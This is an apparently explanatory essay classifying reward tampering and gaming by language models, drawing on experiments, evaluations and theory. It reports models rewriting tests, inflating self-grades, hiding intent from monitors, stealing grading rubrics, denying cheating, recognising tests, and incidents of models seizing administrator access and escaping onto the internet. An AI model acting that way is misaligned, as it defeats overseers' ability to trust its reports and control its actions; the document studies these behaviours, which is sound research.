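In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a real reward to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

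From the start, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but they mostly failed because their new tests contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about 10 training steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in all five repetitions with each model.

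At the end of training, Phi rewrote the tests on 99.9 per cent of new problems and Llama on 78.9 per cent. Versions trained without access to the tests did so on 2.5 and 1.9 per cent when given access. The models that tampered also learned less. When Wu and Tang removed access to the tests, the tampering version of Phi solved 1.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for the version trained without access.

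The size of the rewards helps explain why the models went back to tampering. A model whose programs compile and that solves a fraction p of the problems earns 0.5 + 3p on average by working honestly, and 3.5 by a successful rewrite. The gain from tampering is therefore 3(1 − p), which is largest when the model rarely solves a problem. At p = 0.15, the model earns 0.95 by working honestly. Wu and Tang tested this explanation by giving the models easier problems. Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, returned to tampering. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, and both models then returned to tampering sooner.

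This experiment meets the definition of reward function tampering on all five questions. The function that ran the tests computed the reward, and the reward made sense only if that function tested the programs. The models replaced the function, their reward rose, and training reinforced the change. The models broke a condition even though Wu and Tang gave them write access on purpose. That access imitated a mistake in a system's permissions, so the conditions that matter are those of the designer in the imitated situation, who wants working programs.

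A constructed environment like this one can show that training is enough to produce tampering, and researchers can vary it to learn what makes tampering more likely. It can't show how often tampering occurs elsewhere, because the researchers chose the opportunity to tamper and how hard the honest alternative was. Wu and Tang say their setup does not represent how companies usually configure coding systems. The curriculum experiment has a similar limit. In the version by McKee-Reid and colleagues, every training example was an example of successful cheating, whereas such examples would probably be a small minority in ordinary training. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible" partly for this reason. They think it is clear that models can do these things, but not clear that they would under natural conditions.

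### Models that grade their own answers

If a model's grade of its own answer is its reward, the model can raise the reward without changing any code. Africa and Ting compared three conditions in a self-grading experiment. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded its answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

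The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on summarizing news articles, simple arithmetic and judging whether film reviews were positive. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade the models gave themselves minus their average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the models were overconfident even without it. On the other two tasks, which have clear right answers, grades were barely inflated unless they set the reward.

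The absolute figures for summaries are less reliable than the difference between the two conditions. The outside measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so some of the apparent inflation may come from low ROUGE scores for good summaries. But both conditions used ROUGE, so this shouldn't explain much of the difference between them.

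Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the task. When its grade set the reward, Llama mostly stopped answering correctly, but Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the designer expected of the grade. If the designer relied on it to reflect the quality of the answer, a model that gives itself nearly full marks for everything has tampered with the input to its reward function. The reward rose as a result, and training reinforced the behaviour. But one could also say that the designer agreed to set the reward to whatever number the model reported, in which case the model gamed a bad rule. The first reading fits real systems better, because a developer who trains a model on its own assessments needs those assessments to be informative. The overconfident grades in the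 second condition didn't affect the reward, so they were not reward tampering on either reading.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a text version of DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds to test for input tampering. On one board, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got an average observed reward of 13.26, but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it did the task. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both.

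Using the bucket fits the definition of input tampering, but the result is little evidence of whether the models were pursuing reward. The prompt didn't mention the task or the reward, and Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on this board. An agent that fully exploited the bucket could have reached an observed reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from exploiting it consistently.

### Edits that later versions inherit

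In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked language model agents to improve another machine learning model's test score, and left the scoring script editable. The instructions didn't suggest changing the script, but the agents tried to in half of the episodes. The rate was the same for both language models tested. Each of the two agent designs was used in half of the episodes, so one design may account for all the attempts. When a protected copy of the script computed the score instead, the edits had no effect.

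These agents tampered with a score that was used to evaluate them, not to train them. Their edits also didn't carry over between episodes, because every episode began with fresh copies of the files.

A self-improving agent's edits can last much longer. It consists of a language model and a harness, the code that manages its tools, memory and workflow. In each iteration, the agent changes its own harness and the system tests the new version. Versions that do well become starting points for later ones. An edit to the scoring code can therefore affect scores many iterations later, much as a change to the reward parameter affects later reward along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ in the formal model.

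In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for such edits in published runs of four self-improving systems and an automated research system. The model flagged at least one case of what the paper calls harness tampering in 18.3 per cent of iterations for AFlow, the lowest rate, and 84.6 per cent for ADAS, the highest. The best final agents contained an average of 5.2 such edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both systems, some edits from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

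Harness tampering is a much broader category than reward tampering. It includes edits that lose the record of where data came from or exceed the agent's permissions, whether or not they raise a score. In ADAS, 42 per cent of the reported edits changed how the agent ran, which need not affect its scoring. HyperAgents has better candidates for reward function tampering, since 59 per cent of its 425 reported edits, or about 250, affected evaluation.

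Even those edits meet the definition only if they affected a score that helped decide which versions survived. In that case, selection plays the role of training, as it did for GenProg. An edit's survival doesn't prove that it raised the score, because the system keeps or discards whole versions, so a useless edit can survive alongside a helpful one.

In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues closely matched the harmless edits in their test to the tampering ones, and most real edits should be easier to clear. The audit is therefore better evidence that such edits occur and persist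 than of how common they are.

### Gaming, tampering and the effect of reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model can game the specification. The table sorts the tasks by the 2021 definitions.

| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Sends the rating link less often to unhappy customers | Input tampering if the ratings set the reward |
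| Sales | Records an invalid sale to reach a quota | Input tampering if the record is meant to measure the work; gaming if it is the work |
| Email assistant | Hides an email that recommends a rival assistant | Tampering only if the user's opinion sets the reward |
| Data entry | Invents an answer when the task description is missing | Gaming |
| Programming, easy and hard (two tasks) | Writes code that satisfies a test known to be wrong | Gaming |
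| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picks a wrong answer that the grader will reward | Gaming |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picks a harmful action that earns high reward | Gaming |

None of these behaviours involves changing a scoring program. The customer service task comes closest to tampering. The company tells the model to send the link at the end of every conversation, so the ratings are supposed to reflect all its customers. A model that doesn't send the link to angry customers changes what the average rating measures. But the researchers measured only how often the model left out the link, and didn't train it on any ratings.

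Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training in reasoning that included reinforcement learning. The second model exploited the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. (An increase of 170 per cent would turn a rate of 10 per cent into 27 per cent.) The average increase was 301 per cent on the three coding tasks and 43 per cent on the other five.

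The table lists all three coding tasks (data entry and the two programming tasks) as gaming, and the possible cases of tampering are among the other five tasks. The suite is therefore much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning increases gaming than that it increases tampering. Some of the increase may also come from the later models' greater ability, since the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

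In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a larger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. Thaman lists tampering as one of six types of exploit, but these rates combine all six. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

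Çağatan and Zhao avoided that problem by training models themselves and testing them before and after. On a board modelled on the boat race, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while the hidden measure of progress round the track ended near zero. This is gaming, like the original boat's circling. The models learned it so early that they never tried a full lap, which would have earned them more.

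## Have language models tampered when nobody set them up to?

Language models have also cheated when no researcher had set up the opportunity, both during training and in evaluations of their abilities. Some exploited the tests that checked their work, or considered disabling them. Most of these cases are not reward tampering, because the cheating usually involved an evaluation score rather than a reward, and the model most often looked up the answer, which does not change how answers are scored.

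### Training reward or evaluation score?

NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" to mean a problem in training. It treats loopholes in evaluation tasks as a related problem, and notes that models may have learned to exploit such loopholes during training.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a program and replaces the tests that check the repair with one that any program passes. During training, passing that test earns reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely, so the model has tampered with its reward function. If the model does the same thing in an evaluation, the pass adds a point to a published score. Nobody trains the model to maximize that score, so it isn't an observed reward, and the case falls outside the 2021 definitions.

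Evaluation scores can still work like rewards. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score selects for whatever raised that score, including cheating. It may also reuse the tasks for training. But an outside group that tests a finished model does neither, and most of the published rates come from such groups.

### Cheating during training

Some of the most direct evidence comes from notes that OpenAI's models wrote while working on training tasks. Baker and colleagues published the notes in March 2025, and Rogero quotes from them. In one, a model proposed making a verification function "always return true". In another, a model observed that the tests only ran the program and checked whether it reported success, and proposed reporting success at once whenever the input was empty. In a third, a model proposed reading a variable inside the test, which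 presumably held the expected answer.

Only the proposal about the verification function might be tampering. If that function was part of the scoring, disabling it would be reward function tampering. If it was part of the program OpenAI had asked the model to write, the model was submitting empty work that the tests failed to catch, which is gaming. The quoted note fits both readings. The other two proposals leave the tests unchanged, so they are gaming.

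Alibaba's Qwen Team found a different kind of cheating when it trained a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. The model's agents could find existing solutions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried other commands to get around the restriction. The team also compared training with and without a tool that blocked such hacks, and Rogero reads the result as some evidence that successful cheating in training reinforces itself. The score in this case really was a reward, but an agent that copies a known solution doesn't change how the tests work.

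A model can also exploit a training reward without doing anything that looks like cheating. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT more personality and used a reward model meant to favour a "Nerdy" persona. It also happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their answers, which spread the habit. This is reward gaming, because the reward model was flawed from the start and, as far as Rogero describes it, the feedback loop never altered it.

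In November 2025, Anthropic studied the wider effects of such training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitors and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Researchers have found gaps in this method and don't understand well why it works.

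Rogero's summary doesn't separate hacks that changed the grading from hacks that exploited it. It also doesn't say how much Anthropic had prepared the model to find the hacks, which affects whether the case counts as unplanned. As he summarizes it, the study is evidence about the effects of reward hacking in general, not about tampering in particular. Inoculation prompting would not change how a hack is classified, because a designer who tells a model that it may rewrite the tests still needs the tests intact for the reward to reflect working programs.

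Developers sometimes disclose reward hacking in the system cards they publish with new models to describe abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports hacking during reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarize text in stages. Outsiders can't repeat this review because they see only the examples that a developer chooses to publish. The public record therefore contains much less evidence about how often models tamper in training than about how often they cheat on evaluations.

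Developers can also create a new target for cheating when they try to stop it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can check this reasoning for signs of hacking. Baker and colleagues found that if developers make the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, a model may learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still hacking. The monitor is then part of the reward process, and the written reasoning is its input. If the developer relied on that reasoning to reflect what the model was doing, the case for calling this input tampering is as strong as it is for the inflated grades in the self-grading experiment. One could also call it ordinary deception of a judge, which would make it gaming.

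The most serious recorded incident in training is hard to count as tampering. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the flaws and carried on training. Rogero argues that this training reinforced the models' habit of looking for exploits together, but nothing in his account indicates that the system computed their reward. Like the robot arm that forced its disabled gripper open, the models got round a restriction on what they could do, not on how OpenAI scored them. Days later, OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

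### What each way of cheating changes

Rewriting the tests or the scoring code is the easiest behaviour to classify. If it raises the reward and the developer trains on that reward, the answers to all five questions indicate reward function tampering, as in Wu and Tang's experiment.

Altering the data that a scorer reads is usually input tampering. For example, a model rewarded for making a program run faster might replace the computer's clock with one that always advances by a thousandth of a second. The scorer works as before, but the time it receives no longer depends on how long the program ran. If the model instead edits timing code that is part of the scorer, it tampers with the reward function. Both are tampering, but as with GenProg's answer file, the type depends on what one counts as part of the reward function.

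Models can also get a better time without altering the clock. Claude Mythos Preview ran the same code repeatedly to get a low reading. *Reward Hacking* quotes the model describing one result as "same code, lucky measurement". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had to speed up a program and did an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test timed. Both methods have the form of gaming, because the clock measured correctly and the designers had failed to allow for random variation or for work done elsewhere, much as the Roomba's owner had failed to allow for the robot's lack of rear bumpers.

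Special-casing means writing a program that handles only the visible tests. If the tests of a sorting program use three lists, the program can store the three sorted lists and return the one that matches the input. This is gaming rather than tampering because the tests themselves are unchanged. Fable 5.2 did something milder in the same speed task when it tuned its program closely to the cases that would be used to test it.

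*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks in which agents can either store the test answers or edit the test files. It uses three methods to detect cheating. A check for changes to the test files catches tampering, extra tests hidden from the agent can catch special-casing, and a language model judges the work. The language model detected clear cases so well that the hidden tests added little.

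Looking up the answers is the behaviour most likely to cause disagreement. The designer clearly relied on the model not having them, and a block on certain websites makes that condition explicit. But a model that copies an answer doesn't influence the reward function or the feedback used to train it. The scorer still compares the copied answer with the correct one, as intended, and they match.

Looking up the answers is gaming rather than input tampering, because an honest solution would still earn its proper score afterward, as it would after GenProg's crashing program. The same applies to a model that breaks into the scoring software only to read the answers, as long as it leaves the software unchanged. After a lookup, a correct answer no longer shows that the model can solve the problem, but every successful exploit makes a score less informative about the task. By that standard, all gaming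 would be input tampering.

The table gives the verdicts for cases where the score sets a training reward.

| Behaviour | Effect on the scoring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting tests or scoring code | Changes how the score is computed | Reward function tampering |
| Replacing the clock or data that a scorer reads | Changes what the scorer's input reflects | Input tampering |
| Working outside the timed part, or measuring until lucky | None | Gaming |
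| Special-casing visible tests | None | Gaming |
| Looking up answers | None | Gaming |

If the score is used only for evaluation, none of these behaviours is reward tampering or, strictly speaking, reward gaming. The verdicts still describe what kind of cheating each would have been if the score had been a reward.

### Cheating on evaluations

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task under five different prompts.

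| Prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% |
| Request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Request not to cheat | 80% |
| Request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Explanation that medical researchers would use the result, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The testers stated their assumptions in these prompts, at least in general terms, and the rate of cheating never fell below 70 per cent. This bears on the objection that designers rarely state their assumptions, because an unstated condition can't explain most of the cheating. But METR was measuring finished models, so the results don't show reward tampering, whatever method the models used. They also come from a single task, so we can't infer how often the same models cheated elsewhere.

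METR's *Frontier Risk Report* recorded a similar rate in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. For this study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

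In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final submission. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On METR's suite of software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

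In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing when tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that a model answers by searching the web. The model then looked for the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In June, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution. Rogero cites all of these cases, and in each the model was looking for information. None of the descriptions mentions a model changing how the test computed its score.

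The UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it examined cheated on cyber tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the rates of attempted cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 11.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

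The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not their targets and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers, and some submitted guesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked. The Institute checks runs by hand before it publishes scores, so these attempts should not have inflated its published results.

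Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found more cheating on similar tasks. He ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the standard prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating. Honest solutions therefore made up 26.1 per cent of runs, and passes by cheating about 15 per cent. Earlier, NIST had reported cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a widely used set of cyber tasks, and another study had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs.

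These percentages have different denominators, so one can't read them as a trend. The UK figures are attempts as a share of all runs, the 37.1 per cent is cheating as a share of passes, and the NIST figure is a share of logs. The results would also vary with the tasks, the models and the thoroughness of the audit.

Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, a much larger effect than in METR's test a year earlier. But eight models passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more when given the instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Such probing brings a model closer to the scoring system, where it could do more than read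 an answer.

### The latest measured rates

In December 2026, news stories reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker's front page with others from Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

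| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best evidence that the rate has fallen over time comes from comparing Claude Opus 5 with its successor, Opus 5.5, on the same test. The rate for Opus 5.5 is uncertain, but even the upper end of its confidence interval (1.2 to 7.8 per cent) is well below 14.1 per cent. Comparing the new figures with METR's 80 per cent doesn't measure a fall, because METR used different tasks.

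Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also much wider than tampering. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was careless or worse, but it didn't interfere with any scoring. Because the rate in the table includes all three kinds of cheating, the rate of tampering with the scorer in these scenarios can't be higher, provided that Gray Swan caught every case.

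A measured rate may also be low partly because the model suspects a test. peralice ran Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. But if Fable 5.2 can often recognize a test without the added line, its measured rates will understate how much it cheats in ordinary use.

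Rankings also change from test to test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a benchmark that peralice helps to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30. In some of its runs, Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly marked those runs as cheating. A reviewer who relied on the model's description would have reported a lower rate of cheating.

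Thaman measured a cheating rate of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite.

Most of these tests also measure agents that work alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see one another's work, and measured how often they cheated to pass an automated check. The study covered 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted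 cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. When agents were given a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, 70 per cent of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

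The cheating spread without training, through examples that other agents could read. Cheating rates measured on single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

Reports from ordinary use are less precise, but they show that cheating also happens outside tests. The research organization Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the processes for reviewing their work. It found high rates of both, and classed nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people post about failures far more often than about uneventful sessions,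 so the counts are a poor guide to how often either behaviour occurs.

An agent that rewrites a customer's tests usually isn't earning a training reward, unless the developer later trains on the session. Without a training reward, rewriting the tests doesn't meet the definition of reward tampering, but the customer can no longer use them to tell whether the program works.

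## Do systems tamper because it raises their reward?

The formal claims about tampering concern an agent that maximizes its observed reward. A language model that rewrites its tests may not be such an agent. In Wu and Tang's experiment, training made models rewrite their tests often, because doing so raised the reward. But the models may only have learned a habit of getting tests to pass, without seeking reward.

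A model that rewrites tests out of habit should keep doing so even when the tests no longer affect its reward, mostly in situations like those it met in training. A model that pursues reward should stop rewriting them at that point and look for whatever does affect its reward.

### What the theory assumes about the agent

Everitt and colleagues' theory doesn't settle what a trained system pursues. They call the instrumental goals they find in a diagram "actual means for reward", and whether something is such a means doesn't depend on how the agent thinks. An agent may exploit a means without understanding it, as GenProg did when it deleted the answer file.

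Everitt and colleagues also say that they address only outer alignment, a term they take from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Outer alignment concerns whether a system that optimized the training objective would behave as intended, while inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective.

An incident can therefore confirm part of the theory without revealing a motive. Wu and Tang's results confirm that tampering was a means to reward and that a learning algorithm can find it. They don't show whether the trained models would take other routes to reward, and without knowing that, we can't use a diagram of a new situation to predict what the models would do in it. Cheating on an evaluation is even weaker evidence, because it earns no reward. It resembles what the theory describes, but the link to reward has to come from the model's earlier training or its beliefs.

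### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, using a hypothetical magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody has a program that describes the real world, so the agent must learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

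At first, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box (the box hypothesis) or whatever number the camera sees (the camera hypothesis). The agent can tell them apart by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the box hypothesis is wrong. But no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward is what counts, because the agent learns about its reward only by receiving it.

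The test can be worth trying even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 10 per cent, expects honest work to keep the box at 0.6, and has 1,000 steps left. If the card works, the agent gains 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 40. If the card fails, the agent loses about one step's work. Under the 2021 definitions, an agent that leaves the card in place is tampering with its input.

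The argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must plan ahead using what it has learned, and it must be good enough at forming hypotheses to think of the camera hypothesis. It can't be so biased towards the box hypothesis that a test seems pointless, and the test must not require it to give up much. It also needs actions that can affect the reward channel. Towards AI's summary of the paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, notes that this last assumption fails for an AI with only a few restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible. People may also try to stop the agent, so Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal opponent whenever winning is possible.

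Somebody might remove the card covering the lens, so the agent has reason to keep acquiring resources to protect it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

One reply is to build agents that don't satisfy the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss several such designs and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent maximizes only its next reward, so it has no incentive to spend ten steps preparing a card. An agent trained by imitation copies people instead of searching for the most rewarding action.

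A deeper objection is that the thought experiment assumes an agent that wants to receive high numbers. An agent that cared instead about the number on the box would learn from the card that the camera can be fooled, and would then have no use for the card. The argument shows what a reward maximizer would discover about its reward, but not that training produces reward maximizers.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

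*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training probably won't produce reward optimizers, which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan. Developers often use these methods to train language models.

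Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot had just used to recognize rubbish, pick it up and steer towards the bin. Turner therefore suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", to avoid implying that reward is something the robot must enjoy.

The robot may later work out that the button produces the updates. It could then predict that its own button presses would train it to press the button more often and put away less rubbish. If training has made it care about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button.

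There are theorems that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough. Turner points out that if they applied to people, anyone's learning algorithm could force them to cross the world for an extremely rewarding drug. Real agents can't try everything. In a simple policy gradient method, the expected update is proportional to

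Σₐ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, R(a) is the reward for it, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. An action affects training only when the agent takes it. If the agent tampers in one episode in a million, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that it will do so even once in 10,000 episodes. Otherwise, the reward for tampering has no effect, however large it is.

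Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

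Turner doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible. He accepts that some people seem to value reward for its own sake, and he expects trained agents to have weaker, secondary values about reward. He also accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward by definition, would seize control of its reward.

### How far each argument reaches

The arguments of Turner and of Cohen and colleagues mostly concern different agents, so both could be right. An agent that uses a model of the world to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward in a straightforward sense. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern Branwen as arguing that this description fits a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A policy gradient method could also produce a network that plans this way internally, so knowing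 the training method isn't enough to tell whether an agent pursues reward.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. The robot starts with no concept of reward. Before a language model earns its first reward, it has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that cheat. If it reasons about what the grader will check and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning along with whatever else it did to earn the score. Turner gives a human example of the same process, in which someone thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be before eating it. In 2022 Turner had not yet analysed how pretraining on text would change the argument, but noted that training on a broad set of tasks might favour thoughts about reward. If a model is trained on both mazes and sonnets, its maze skills help only with mazes, but attention to the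 grader could help with both.

The argument about exploration also fails when the model already tries to tamper. Wu and Tang's models did so from the start of training, so training could reinforce the attempts. In the curriculum experiment, models edited the mock reward function even though such edits had never earned reward, so tampering can also generalize from similar behaviour. But the models rarely made these edits, which is closer to what Turner would expect than to what a committed reward optimizer would do.

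### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed the grader rewarded (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The boat in *CoastRunners* was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it collected points without representing a grader.

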